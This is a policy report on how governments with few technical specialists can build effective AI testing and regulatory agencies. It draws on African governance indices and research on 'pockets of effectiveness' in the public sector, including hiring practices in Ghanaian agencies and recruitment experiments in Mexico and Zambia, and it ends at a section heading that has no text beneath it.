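# Building capable AI oversight agencies in governments with thin technical capacity

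## What does an AI oversight agency do, and what is missing where capacity is thin?

An AI oversight agency is a public body that tests, monitors or regulates artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some are AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and advise the government on their risks, usually without power to punish companies. Others are AI regulators, which have legal power to demand information, set conditions or impose penalties on those who make or use AI. Several rich states now have one or both. Governments with few technical specialists and a weak civil service want them too. They can pass a law or open an office fairly quickly, but finding people who can tell whether an AI system works is much harder.

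Institutes and regulators differ most clearly when a company refuses to cooperate. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) notes that safety institutes get access to the models they test through voluntary arrangements with the developers. If a developer refuses, an institute can do little except tell its minister, whereas a regulator can compel the company to comply. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the European Union's AI Act requires of the maker of a high-risk system, which must manage the system's risks, document it, provide for human oversight and keep monitoring it once it is on the market. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is lighter, relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private firms.

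An agency can regulate AI without having "AI" in its name. A central bank does so when it examines how lenders use credit-scoring software, and a data protection authority does so when it investigates a facial recognition scheme.

### The jobs and their inputs

Most people associate these agencies with testing. A tester writes a set of tasks, runs the model on them and scores the answers. The safety institutes concentrate on a few severe dangers: whether a model can help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, mount a cyberattack, deceive the people evaluating it or act on its own in unsafe ways. This work requires biologists, security experts and engineers, and often access to a model before its release. By contrast, a health ministry that wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe advice in a local language needs nurses who speak the language, a few hundred realistic questions, a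 doctor to mark the answers and an ordinary paid account.

Tracking incidents means collecting reports of harm, deciding which ones count and looking for patterns. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* gives 362 incidents in 2025 from one public database, up from 233 in 2024. It also gives 435 reports in January 2026 alone from a separate monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The totals are so far apart that the two trackers must be counting different things. An agency needs its own definition of an incident, and people willing to send in reports, before it can tell whether harm is rising in the country.

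Advising ministers takes almost no equipment, but it does take someone technical enough to read a company's safety claims critically and senior enough for a minister to believe. To write standards, an agency sets out the evidence a firm should have before it sells or uses a system. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute and still carry no penalty for a firm that ignores it.

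Governments also buy AI, and an agency can check a system before a ministry signs the contract. This needs little new law, because the state is the customer and can make passing a test a condition of payment.

Inspecting firms that use AI is slower. An inspector visits a bank, asks for its records of refused loans, and checks whether staff can overrule the software and whether they ever do. If the bank has broken a rule, the agency moves to enforcement, which requires evidence that will stand up in court and enough money to see an appeal through.

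The inputs differ a good deal from job to job:

| Job | Specialists | Computing power | Access to models | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Engineers, plus experts in the hazard or sector | Small for question sets, large for long trials | Public version for many local tests; early or deeper access for severe dangers | None if the developer agrees |
| Tracking incidents | Analysts, sector investigators | Little | Usage records when investigating a case | A duty on firms to report helps |
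| Advising ministers | A few senior technical staff | Little | Mostly published information | None |
| Checking government purchases | Procurement officers, an engineer, a sector expert | Small | Trial version and documents from the seller | Purchasing rules and contract terms |
| Writing standards | Engineers, lawyers, sector experts | Little | Useful for checking that a standard is workable | A statute, if the standard is to bind |
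| Inspecting firms that use AI | Inspectors, auditors, data analysts | Small | The system as installed, with its records | Power to enter premises and demand documents |
| Enforcing the law | Lawyers, investigators, expert witnesses | Little | Evidence about the system in dispute | Power to fine, order changes or stop a use |

Skilled people, many of whom are not AI researchers, matter for all seven jobs, while large amounts of computing power matter for only part of one.

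### Four shortages

A government has thin technical capacity when it is short of the people, money, access or procedures it needs to judge AI systems itself. Access means access to both the models and the computing power needed to test them. The four are worth distinguishing because a government can have enough of three and still be unable to judge AI systems for lack of the fourth.

Of the shortages agencies face, the shortage of skilled people extends furthest into wealthy countries. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems. Poorer states have far fewer specialists to draw on. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which presents a governance index of all 54 African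 states, estimates that about 3% of the world's AI talent lives on the continent. Low local pay sends specialists abroad or into remote work for foreign employers, so even those who stay may be unavailable to the government. Besides engineers, Prabhakar and colleagues count officials, lawyers, auditors and sector specialists among the people a state needs to govern the AI systems in use.

Funding can be too small or end too soon. In March 2026, officials from 12 African countries compared their difficulties at a workshop in Nairobi. The OECD's case study of the workshop, *AI governance in Africa*, lists tight budgets, falling foreign aid, competing priorities and the delay before AI brings benefits. AI systems need monitoring and maintenance for as long as they run, but funding often stops when the pilot ends. A budget protected by statute would help an agency survive such cuts, but Lawyers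 Hub found that these budgets are exceptionally rare in Africa.

According to the United Nations panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Africa has 18% of the world's people and, by Lawyers Hub's figures, under 1% of its data-centre capacity. These numbers are a better guide to who can build models than to who can test them, because an agency can rent computing power and many tests run on a model that stays in the developer's own data centre. For those tests, a shortage of computing power is a shortage of money. But renting does not give an agency access to what a company withholds, such as an unreleased version or the records of how people have used a system. Rich states have this problem too, since their own institutes depend on the developers' consent.

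Procedure is the easiest of the four to overlook. An agency needs written rules for turning a test result into a decision, including who may order a test, what score counts as failure, who signs the finding and how the firm can appeal. The European Union has money, specialists and binding law, but its procedures are still incomplete. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the AI Act's operation depends partly on technical standards that are not yet complete, and that a 2026 regulation has revised the dates for several high-risk obligations.

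In Africa, the procedures are often missing even where laws exist. Shehu and Onunwa (2025) report in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* that 35 African countries have data protection laws, but few have regulators technically able to audit an algorithm. Most of the national AI strategies they reviewed have no indicators or reporting system to track progress. The OECD's case study describes a similar situation from the officials' perspective, with unclear mandates and weak coordination between ministries.

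A government that lacks all four cannot add them one at a time in any order. Donated computers sit idle without staff. Well-trained staff without a procedure write reports that nobody has to answer, and the best of them will probably leave after a year or two.

### Africa in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI measures how far governments have turned their commitments on AI into working rules and institutions. Its second edition compares 135 countries. A local expert in each country collected evidence on laws, policies and their implementation, covering November 2023 to September 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank that publishes the index, gives the main results in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Africa has the lowest average of any region, 22 out of 100 against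 roughly 35 for the world. Of the 39 African countries in the index, only Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco score above the world average.

Across those 39 countries, the researchers found 170 cases in which a policy framework covered a topic on the index's list, but only 21% of these frameworks were legally enforceable. Most of the others were strategies, guidance or drafts. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that 79.5% of all the African indicators in the index had no framework at all, and 4.68% had a fully binding one.

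African governments had put 65.52% of their frameworks on labour and skills into practice, which is above the world average, but only 20.45% of those on ethics and sustainability. A plausible reason is that a ministry can start a training course with its existing staff but would have to find specialists to supervise other people's systems.

The scores measure more than technical capacity. The index also covers gender, the environment and workers' rights, and it gives credit for policy on each. Nigeria scored 45.93, ahead of Singapore at 45.21 and China at 43.58, but it is unlikely to be better equipped than China to test a frontier model. A low score is fair evidence that rules and institutions are missing, but a high score is much weaker evidence that anyone in the government can examine an AI system.

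Still, the separate index from Lawyers Hub supports the same conclusion. It scored each African state on 80 indicators, and every sub-region scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation. About 15 states had adopted a national AI framework and 24 more were drafting one. Lawyers Hub concludes that the next phase is about "budgets and staff, not more documents".

African states also have different starting points, so advice that suits South Africa may be useless in Chad. In a 195-country readiness index reported by iAfrica, South Africa scores 55.23 on AI infrastructure, while Burundi, Chad, Niger and the Republic of Congo score below 20.

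### What a country that only imports AI has to oversee

American and Chinese companies develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. A ministry in Lusaka has no say in how they do it, but it does have a say in how Zambian hospitals, banks and government departments use those models.

Orembo, who works at the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as helping with a cyberattack. Deployment risks come from where and how people use it. In her view, a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a new setting, because the people and institutions around it have changed. She cites an example from the United Nations panel, in which machine translations turned antibiotics into insecticides. An evaluator who does not speak the language will miss that error, no matter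 how good the laboratory is. She argues from examples and does not count how often such failures occur, but her explanation is credible. According to the OECD's case study, most commercial systems had little African-language text in their training data, which makes them less accurate.

Hospitals are the clearest case, but what they buy is only part of the problem. The United Nations panel reports that about one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. Patients have those conversations on their own phones, so checks on hospital purchases don't cover them, and an agency would have to test the popular chatbots directly.

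In banking, the danger is harder to notice. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that systems trained on Western data often miss local conditions. A lending model that relies on payslips will reject market traders who reliably repay in cash. The developer has no reason to notice, but a central bank could ask lenders for refusal rates by occupation.

During an election, an electoral commission may have only a day or two to determine whether a recording of a candidate is genuine. Only 49 of the 135 countries in the Global Index have any framework on AI-assisted misinformation and violence.

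The government's own use of AI also needs oversight. The Global Center on AI Governance reports credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries, while only 18% of countries require the government to disclose the AI systems it uses. An oversight agency may have to examine a welfare or surveillance system that belongs to the minister who sets the agency's budget.

An importing country may not need a new agency. The OECD's case study argues that where capacity is limited, better enforcement of existing data protection, consumer and sector laws may achieve more than creating another institution. This is a serious objection to a large new regulator, but a weaker one to a small technical unit that serves health, banking and election authorities, because they already have legal mandates but lack people who can assess an AI system. Their reach over a developer abroad is limited in any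 case, and the case study lists little beyond taxes on local revenue and conditions for entering the market. A government still has all its ordinary powers over the local bank or hospital that uses the system.

Local adaptation gives oversight agencies more to check. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises developing countries to adapt imported tools to their languages and institutions rather than build giant models of their own. Once a local firm has retrained a foreign model on, say, Hausa medical notes, the foreign developer's test results no longer describe the product that patients use.

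Most governments that face AI oversight work cannot wait for their whole civil service to improve first. Researchers use the term "pocket of effectiveness", or "island of excellence", for a public organisation that fulfils its mandate relatively well in a state where most do not. They have studied for decades how such organisations arise. If the conditions that produce them can be recreated on purpose, a government might build one competent AI oversight agency without first reforming the rest of the state.

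## Do effective agencies arise in weak states, and how do we know?

Effective public agencies have existed inside badly run states for centuries. Leonard (2008), in *Where Are ‘Pockets’ of Effective Agencies Likely in Weak Governance States*, gathers examples from historians and political scientists. Britain ran its navy to high professional standards more than a hundred years before it cleaned up its army, which was incompetent and full of patronage appointments. Civil service reform began fifty years after the army's. In the United States, a few agencies kept high professional standards through the most corrupt periods of the nineteenth century. Brazil's military dictatorship had capable agencies for promoting industry, while its social service agencies were in disarray.

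Agencies within one country can differ as much as countries do. The sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell reports in *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020) that the gap in corruption scores between Ghana's best and worst agencies is about as wide as the gap between Belgium and Mozambique. Ghana's national average is therefore a poor guide to any particular Ghanaian agency.

Michael Roll, who directed a study of seven Nigerian public organisations in 2009 and 2010, gives the usual definition of a pocket of effectiveness in *Can ‘Pockets of Effectiveness’ trigger public sector transformation in Africa?* (2011). Such an organisation is "relatively effective" at providing what its mandate requires. "Relatively" means that a Nigerian agency is compared with other Nigerian agencies. The mandate requirement excludes an office that is effective only at something else, such as finding jobs for the ruling party's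 supporters. Hickey (2019), in *The politics of state capacity and development in Africa*, notes that the definition also excludes one-off projects and non-governmental organisations. Leonard adds that the performance should last about ten years, long enough to outlive a political cycle. No AI safety institute can meet that condition yet, since the oldest opened in 2023.

Robert Daland, who studied Brazil, was the first to call effective agencies in weak states "pockets of productivity". Leonard took up the idea in a 1991 book on four Kenyan public managers. In 1997 Merilee Grindle drew attention to managerial culture, including a widely held sense of purpose among staff. These researchers worked on different countries and sometimes did not cite one another, so for years their findings hardly formed a field. Roll brought the work together under the name "pockets of effectiveness".

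McDonnell then put the idea in more precise economic terms. Weak states have few trained officials and little money, and they tend to spread both so thinly across every office that these resources achieve almost nothing. If a state concentrates them in one organisation, she argues, that organisation can start to work well even though the rest of the state has not improved. Of the arguments in this literature, hers comes closest to supporting one AI unit rather than a lone specialist in each ministry.

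Sam Hickey, a professor of politics at the University of Manchester, thinks a country's politics produces both its effective and its ineffective agencies. He prefers to call the effective ones "pockets" rather than "islands" because an island sounds cut off from its surroundings.

### Management or politics

By 2008 the literature had too many explanations. Almost every study looked closely at a few cases and came away with new hypotheses, and almost nobody weighed the hypotheses against each other. Leonard listed about sixty of them and sorted them into five groups, each with its own account of why some agencies do well:

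- Management: leaders hire and reward people for performance, handle money honestly and set goals that staff and outsiders respect.
- Function: some work is easier to do well, because its results are quick and visible or because a respected profession, such as medicine, is in charge of it.
- The process of reform: a reform survives if its benefits arrive before its costs reach anyone powerful.
- Political institutions: a president with a disciplined majority can start a reform easily, while a system with many veto points makes reform harder to start and also harder to undo.
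- Political economy: the distribution of power in a country, and what powerful groups want from the state, eventually override everything else.

Roll later reduced the five groups to three factors by combining those concerned with politics, and Hickey adopted his version. More than one of the explanations can be true, but they lead to different advice. A government that wants an AI oversight agency should look for an excellent director if management decides the outcome, but if political economy does, it should first ask which powerful people would want to keep the agency open.

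The best quantitative evidence supports management as the explanation. Milton Esman and Norman Uphoff examined 150 local rural organisations, including cooperatives and development associations, and found that performance was more strongly associated with managerial factors than with the organisations' circumstances. Good handling of resources mattered most. Uphoff later worked on two collections of successful cases, several of them in the public sector. He wrote to Leonard in 2007 that he could not see that an organisation's place in the government structure had made any difference.

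Esman and Uphoff could include only organisations that someone had already documented, and they deliberately left out government agencies. The study therefore omits the organisations in which politics affects management most directly. A village cooperative can choose its own treasurer, but in a government department a minister or a civil service commission often makes the appointment.

Leonard also concluded that politics was the largest ultimate cause of good management, working partly through an agency's function. Management affects performance directly, so the two should correlate whatever causes good or bad management. Suppose a minister fills an agency with relatives and the agency fails. A researcher who records both hiring practices and political conditions may find that bad hiring is the better statistical predictor of the failure, although the minister caused the bad hiring. Leonard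 asked why so many agencies lack good management when its importance is so widely known. If the reason were ignorance, training should have cured it, but donors had paid for a great deal of training and advice with poor results.

This is persuasive but not proof, because donors' projects may have failed simply because they were bad projects. Leonard himself wrote that researchers can almost never predict more than half the variation in social outcomes. He also thought long odds could be worth taking. He noted that only about a third of new American businesses succeed, and that a one-in-three chance of quadrupling one's money is better than near-certain interest of 2%. Even if the other two attempts in three lose everything, the average return is a third more than the amount invested. But while a donor with thirty projects can count on something like that average, a government founding its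 only AI agency can't, because it has only one attempt.

### Fifteen agencies in five countries

Hickey designed his project to examine the political explanation. In his view, earlier researchers had treated effective agencies as exceptions to their countries' politics, and nobody had compared them systematically across different kinds of political system. His comparison starts from the political settlement, which is the distribution of power among a country's elites and the social groups they must satisfy. In some countries one leader or party dominates and can plan for decades, while in others rival coalitions are close in strength and expect to replace each other at elections.

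The team began with Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia, which represent different settlements, and later added Kenya. In the original four countries, they surveyed experts to identify which public organisations performed well. The experts mostly named economic agencies, so the team focused on the finance ministry, central bank and revenue authority in each country, fifteen agencies in all. They then wrote detailed case studies and compared them across countries.

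Hickey published the full results in 2023 as *Pockets of Effectiveness and the Politics of State-building and Development in Africa*. The agencies did best when a ruler needed what they produced and when their leaders were good at both politics and the technical work. Concentrated power often helped but did not guarantee good performance. The same agency could be strong in one period and weak in another.

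Successive governments sometimes protect an agency because they all need what it produces. In his 2019 review of earlier research, Hickey mentions Ghana's Cocoa Board, which rival parties have all protected because cocoa is one of the state's main sources of foreign exchange. There is no obvious equivalent reason to protect an AI oversight agency, since a government that neglects AI oversight doesn't lose foreign exchange.

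### How much the studies can prove

Most of this research began with successful agencies. Studying them is a sensible way to learn how good agencies work, but it can't reliably show what makes them good because it leaves out how often agencies with the same features fail. For example, if ten effective agencies all had forceful directors, the directors would look important. But if ninety ineffective agencies also had forceful directors, they probably were not.

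McDonnell's book, which DeMattee (2021) reviews in *Bureaucrats at Work*, addresses part of the problem. It draws on about a hundred interviews and centres on four unusually effective Ghanaian units. McDonnell compared each of them with another unit doing similar work in the same parent organisation, so features of that organisation are unlikely to explain why one does better. This is a real advance on a collection of success stories, but it still leaves out teams that tried the same methods and failed. DeMattee judges that neither this book nor any earlier study definitively explains why some public agencies succeed while so many around them fail.

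He also says McDonnell's theory may hold only for units of technical experts. That would limit the theory's use for a post office, but it matters less for an agency that tests AI systems.

The economist Barbara Grosh's study of Kenyan agriculture comes closest to a complete record, though it covers only one sector of one country. She examined every state-owned agricultural enterprise in Kenya over twenty years and found that performance was generally poor, but some enterprises performed very well. Leonard knew of no other systematic data set of this kind on the subject.

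Another weakness in the evidence is that expert surveys measure reputation, and experts probably know some agencies much better than others. Economists, lenders and foreign donors deal with the central bank and the finance ministry all the time, but few of them will have an opinion on a district veterinary office. Knowing that an agency is admired can also change how people describe it. They may remember a stubborn director as principled if the agency succeeded and as difficult if it failed.

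Anyone can at least check an economic agency's reputation against inflation or tax receipts, but an AI institute has no comparable figure. A fall in reported incidents might mean that AI systems have become safer, or that people have stopped reporting.

Researchers also do not always mean the same thing by a good agency. Leonard describes three standards: freedom from patronage and corruption, accountability to the public, and efficiency. An organisation can meet one without meeting the others. The Ghanaian corruption scores measure only part of what makes an agency good, because an office free of corruption can still get very little done.

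The sample in Hickey's study is narrow. Almost all the agencies in it work on economic management, which gets more attention from presidents and international lenders than most other public work does. For questions about national politics, the fifteen agencies amount to five cases, because the three in each country answer to the same rulers. Five countries are enough to show that a political explanation is plausible and to trace how it works, but too few to separate the effect of the political settlement from other differences between countries such as Rwanda and Zambia.

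Separate research on executive agencies does cover failed attempts to build effective agencies. Executive agencies are units that a government takes out of a ministry and gives some control over their own money, staff and management. Britain created many of them in a programme called Next Steps, and British aid officials then promoted the model abroad. Roll compared this research with his own subject. In Britain, the agencies managed their own functions better, but the programme did not save money or improve efficiency. In developing countries, procedures often improved and staff became more committed, but there was little evidence of better services. Several studies found that performance rose at first and then often dropped.

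Roll attributes part of the disappointment to why the agencies were created. Donors had pressed for them, often when governments had little freedom to refuse. Some governments agreed in order to avoid privatisation or to move spending off the main budget, and some senior officials wanted the higher salaries. Pockets of effectiveness, by contrast, usually have domestic origins, and some emerge through unusual, unplanned political events.

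These results are discouraging for anyone planning an AI oversight agency, because a new body with a foreign-inspired design, a special pay scale and donor money resembles a new executive agency more than a mature central bank. Roll warns that evaluations from developing countries are few and that conditions varied, so the research doesn't give a failure rate. It does show that governments have often copied the outward form of an effective agency without getting the same results.

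### Two kinds of work inside a central bank

Performance also varies within a single agency. Hickey's 2023 study distinguishes logistical tasks, which a small group of experts can complete mostly on its own, from transactional tasks, which need many face-to-face dealings and case-by-case judgements.

To keep prices stable, a few economists at a central bank collect data on inflation, lending and the exchange rate, run forecasts and recommend an interest rate. A committee then votes, and the bank announces the result. The decision may be difficult, but perhaps thirty people in one building can make it, and it applies to the whole economy at once.

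The central banks in Hickey's study tended to do better at price stability than at supervising commercial banks. In supervision, inspectors visit each bank, read its loan files and judge whether borrowers can repay. If a large loan to a senator's brother looks bad, someone has to write that down, tell the bank's owners to find more capital, and perhaps recommend closing the bank. Junior as well as senior staff make hundreds of such judgements, and each one has an identifiable loser, who may offer a bribe or telephone a minister.

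The distinction is useful but doesn't always hold. Leonard notes that Grindle did not find an agency's function to be a good predictor of success. Some revenue authorities, including Uganda's for a time, have been among the admired agencies, though they deal with taxpayers regularly. McDonnell's four Ghanaian units include the commercial courts, where every case is a face-to-face dispute. Nigeria also has an agency against human trafficking, which Hickey says was created because the vice-president's wife took a personal interest in the issue.

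In several of these cases, it seems to help that somebody influential notices the result. A ruler sees the tax revenue, and a company sees its lawsuit settled. Leonard draws on Arturo Israel, who analysed World Bank projects and argued that work goes better when its effects are intense, immediate, easy to identify and concentrated on a particular group. Leonard therefore ranks curative medicine as the most promising of the services he considered, although doctors see patients one at a time. He ranks preventive medicine lower because its benefit is mostly illness that does not occur, which the public notices only now and then, and because the professionals who run it have less power.

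The successes of AI oversight, like those of preventive medicine, are hard to see. If a hospital never installs an unsafe chatbot, its patients don't know they avoided harm. An agency that inspects banks' lending software would therefore face the difficulties of transactional work without the visible revenue that gives rulers a reason to protect a tax office.

The oversight jobs divide roughly as follows, though several contain both kinds of work.

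| Job | What a small expert group can do largely by itself | What needs repeated dealings and separate judgements | Main character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Write the tasks, run them and score the answers | Negotiate with developers for early or deeper access | Logistical |
| Advising ministers | Read the evidence and write a brief | Keep the trust of ministers and their staff | Logistical |
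| Writing standards | Draft the requirements and check that they are workable | Consult firms, which will want softer terms | Mostly logistical |
| Tracking incidents | Define an incident and analyse the reports | Persuade firms, hospitals and the public to report, then investigate | Mixed |
| Checking government purchases | Test a product before the ministry signs | Deal with sellers and with officials who want the contract | Mixed |
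| Inspecting firms that use AI | Choose which firms to visit and design the checklist | Visit them, question staff and judge each case | Transactional |
| Enforcing the law | Set out a policy on penalties | Gather evidence, negotiate, go to court and answer appeals | Transactional |

Hickey's results are most relevant to testing, advice and the drafting of standards. They are much less relevant to inspection and enforcement, where bank supervision, tax collection and the courts are better comparisons. They are also a weak guide to incident reporting, which depends on thousands of people outside the agency who gain nothing by filling in a form. Purchasing falls in between, because engineers can test a benefits system in a week, but the official who has to reject it may be turning down a supplier with friends in the cabinet.

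Even testing is only partly comparable to price stability. When a central bank changes its interest rate, commercial banks have to adjust because their own funding costs change. A poor test score has no automatic effect. A health ministry has to stop buying the product, or a regulator has to order its withdrawal, and either must deal with particular firms that will object. A government could therefore give testing to a small expert team and still need a capable body elsewhere to act on the results.

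## How do effective agencies find and keep skilled staff?

If McDonnell is right about concentrating scarce staff, a government with twelve people who understand AI would usually waste them by posting one to each of twelve ministries instead of putting them all in one agency, even though spreading them out looks fairer. In her study of four Ghanaian units, she explains why and describes in unusual detail how a strong organisation selects able people from a labour market where they are rare.

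### Why able people achieve little alone

An effective agency needs staff with technical skills, such as econometrics or radio engineering. It also needs staff who habitually finish on time, keep records and treat a stranger's file the same as a cousin's. Employers in rich countries seldom have to search for these habits, because most applicants have them. McDonnell cites the organisational scholar James March, who argued that American managers are so alike in these respects that their differences barely predict who will succeed. In Ghana, fewer people have had the chance to acquire these habits, and a CV rarely shows who has acquired them.

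A skilled new hire at a ministry may work hard, but the figures she needs arrive late from another office, and her drafts are delayed because her superior has left early. McDonnell calls people in this position "isolates". Many resign. Others stay but work less hard once they learn that their effort changes nothing.

If ten people who finish their work on time share an office, much of the work each one depends on also arrives on time. A new recruit sees colleagues staying until the budget is done and takes this as normal, which is how a shared culture begins. The group then finds it easier to recognise and attract similar people. This depends on the unit having enough control over its own hiring. If a minister can fill half the posts with supporters, a newcomer is as likely to copy the supporters as the staff who stay to finish the budget.

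An AI specialist in a health ministry could easily become isolated. She can test a diagnostic chatbot, but she needs a doctor to grade its answers and a lawyer to write the passing score into the contract. If neither has time, the ministry will probably buy the product untested. An agency that employs all three has a better chance of finishing the test before the contract is signed.

McDonnell does not say how large a cluster has to be. In her advice to companies, she imagines an employer scattering six or ten well-trained people across as many departments, where existing habits overwhelm them, but the numbers are only illustrative. She also expects deliberate clustering to matter most in countries with a moderate supply of capable staff, because they end up together anyway where they are plentiful, and a government with almost none has nobody to cluster. Ghana's flagship university produces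 economists and engineers every year, but a state with three people who can evaluate an AI model would first have to train more or bring some home from abroad.

### How four Ghanaian units chose their staff

McDonnell picked the units by asking outside experts and senior officials which parts of the Ghanaian state worked best. The four units are the central bank's monetary policy analysts, the Commercial Courts, a finance ministry division that researches tax and spending policy, and the spectrum managers of the National Communications Authority, who monitor how broadcasters and phone companies use the airwaves. All four had to screen out candidates who relied mainly on a powerful relative, then look for working habits that a CV does not show.

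Formal qualifications were not enough. Officials in both weak and strong units assumed that a recruit must hold the advertised degree, and McDonnell met nobody in a paid post who lacked it. When an advert asks for any social science degree, many children of influential families qualify. An engineering degree is harder to get, so fewer people will complete one just to get a job through a relative.

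The Bank of Ghana used many interviewers to guard against favoritism in hiring. Its human resources staff drew up a long list of candidates from unsolicited applications and economics professors' recommendations. After that, officials could remove names but not add them. Candidates interviewed first with human resources, then with a committee of division heads who made them defend their university thesis, and finally with the board, including the governor. Every committee member had a veto. An influential relative would have had to win over officials of very different ranks who moved in different circles. One long-serving official told McDonnell, "Daddy can't dash all those people," using a local word for bribing.

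The communications regulator had fewer rounds of interviews, so it tried to prevent applicants from applying pressure by describing itself in job adverts only as a public-sector organisation. A human resources official explained that applicants who knew the employer would turn up in person or bring a letter from a member of parliament. The regulator already had a sound written hiring procedure, but a previous director had often slipped favoured candidates into the final round. The next director supported hiring on merit, and the practice stopped.

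The spectrum managers' work put off some unsuitable applicants, since anyone who wanted a quiet government job could find one elsewhere. Fewer than sixty people covered the whole country, and they made long trips to remote districts for no extra pay.

Ghana's judicial service does not advertise judgeships. Chief Justice George Kingsley Acquah, who set up the Commercial Courts, asked around about how candidates had behaved in earlier jobs. One had worked for the state's human rights and anti-corruption commission, so he contacted a senior official who had seen the candidate's work there. Clerks and the staff who prepare court records went through similar checks. Acquah passed over more senior judges, some of whom grumbled.

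The finance ministry's division worked with people before hiring them. Ghanaian graduates do a year of national service, so the division could see how one worked during that year before deciding whether to offer a job. This was valuable because managers find it very hard to dismiss a civil servant. The division also tried out officials from elsewhere in the ministry. The director at the time of McDonnell's visit had held another post when the division's acting head started giving him extra reports to write and then suggested a transfer.

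Acquah's private inquiries look much like favouritism from the outside, and a less scrupulous chief justice could have used the same freedom to appoint friends. The regulator's experience suggests that a written procedure gives little protection against a director who ignores it. McDonnell's evidence comes mainly from people the units hired. She interviewed at most five officials in each comparison unit and did not follow rejected candidates, so she can show how the units recruited but not how much each step improved the result.

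The finance ministry's approach looks the easiest for an AI agency to copy. A supervised trial shows a candidate's skill and working habits better than a certificate in AI, which is not hard to earn. The agency could give a candidate a health chatbot and a few days to find where its advice is dangerous, then check whether the candidate's notes are clear enough for someone else to repeat the test.

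### Working for less than the market pays

The Ghanaian units recruited without competitive salaries. In 2006 the average government worker in Ghana earned 68% of the average private-sector wage, so matching it would have taken a raise of almost 50%. One young economist in the finance ministry's division told McDonnell that he took the job, which paid about $105 a month, to gain experience in the subject he had studied.

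The people who accepted such terms were mostly either young or well established. Young graduates often had some family support. Their director took them into important meetings, and they expected to use that exposure to get into graduate school, international organisations or private firms. Older recruits had savings from private practice or work abroad. They wanted influence, professional standing or a chance to serve the country, and several hoped for promotion to the top of their profession. One senior official at the communications regulator had spent ten or twelve years in the private sector and felt no need to return.

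The units had few skilled people in mid-career. Ghanaians of that age usually have children and other relatives to support, and most cannot afford to live on a government salary. This shortage would probably hurt an AI agency more than it hurt the Commercial Courts. Recent graduates can run tests that others have designed, and a retired executive can advise a minister, but the engineers best able to design a new test or find the flaws in a company's safety claims are often in mid-career.

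Young staff also leave. When McDonnell asked the finance division's youngest members where they expected to be in five years, only one considered staying in the civil service. An agency that depends on such people has to recruit every year and make sure someone else can repeat each test. It can try to keep the better ones by promoting them, but civil service rules can make that harder. For more than five years in the 1990s, the same division had no official head. The most suitable person did the job without the title, because appointing him would have offended officials with more seniority.

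McDonnell sees some advantage in demanding hard work for ordinary government pay, because it discourages applicants who only want security. That is plausible, but she could observe only the people who took the jobs, so her interviews can't show who would have applied for a higher salary or whether those people would have cared less about public service. Researchers in Mexico and Zambia tested this more directly.

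### Two experiments on who applies

The Mexican government needed development agents to work in municipalities, many of them poor. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive to run an experiment. Recruitment sites announced different salaries, chosen at random, so any systematic difference between the applicants should have come from the pay rather than the place. Applicants then took exams designed to measure intellectual ability, personality and motivation. The researchers also randomised the job offers, which let them study who accepted as well as who applied. *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports a sample of 1,920 people from 113 schools in 106 localities.

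Higher pay attracted applicants with higher measured intelligence and more suitable personalities, and they were no less inclined towards public service. It also made people more likely to accept an offer. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated an elasticity of labour supply of about two, meaning that a 10% higher salary would bring in roughly 20% more workers. Many people turned down jobs that were far away or in municipalities with worse conditions, but fewer did so when the pay was higher. These results don't show how well the people hired later did the work.

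The Zambian experiment did follow recruits into the job. The health ministry was hiring for a new post, community health worker, and Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020, *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*) varied the adverts by district. Some stressed career prospects, and others stressed the chance to help the community. The sample was 1,585 applicants in 48 districts, according to *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia* by Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), the research organisation that ran the study on the ground.

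Career adverts attracted applicants who were, on average, less motivated by helping others, but Ashraf and colleagues found this trade-off only among the less talented. At the top of the pool, the adverts drew applicants who were more talented and cared just as much about helping, and the ministry hired from this group. The result therefore depended partly on good selection. If a patron had chosen from the same applicants, the career adverts might have produced a worse group of health workers.

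An earlier version of the paper, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016), reports that recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits than other recruits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight children fell by five percentage points, which the final version expresses as a 25% fall in child malnutrition. A still earlier version, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2014), found that recruits from the career districts were just as likely as the others to stay in their posts over eighteen months.

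Both experiments are evidence against the fear that people drawn to a public agency by money or ambition won't care about its purpose. They are a weaker guide to hiring AI specialists, because the jobs were entry-level and competition for recruits was mainly local. A talented school-leaver in rural Zambia may have few better offers, but a good AI engineer can work remotely for a foreign company at several times a government salary. The Mexican elasticity is based on moderate differences in pay and shouldn't be applied to a gap that large. British and EU efforts to hire AI experts are a closer comparison.

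The career prospects also have to be real. An agency of twelve has perhaps two or three posts above the lowest one, far fewer than a national health service. It could still offer transfers to the central bank or the data protection authority, paid study, or credit for published work. It would have to mention these in its job adverts, which is hard to do while hiding its name, as the Ghanaian regulator does. Giving several interviewers vetoes would provide some protection against patrons without withholding this information from good applicants.

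### Twelve specialists, scattered or together

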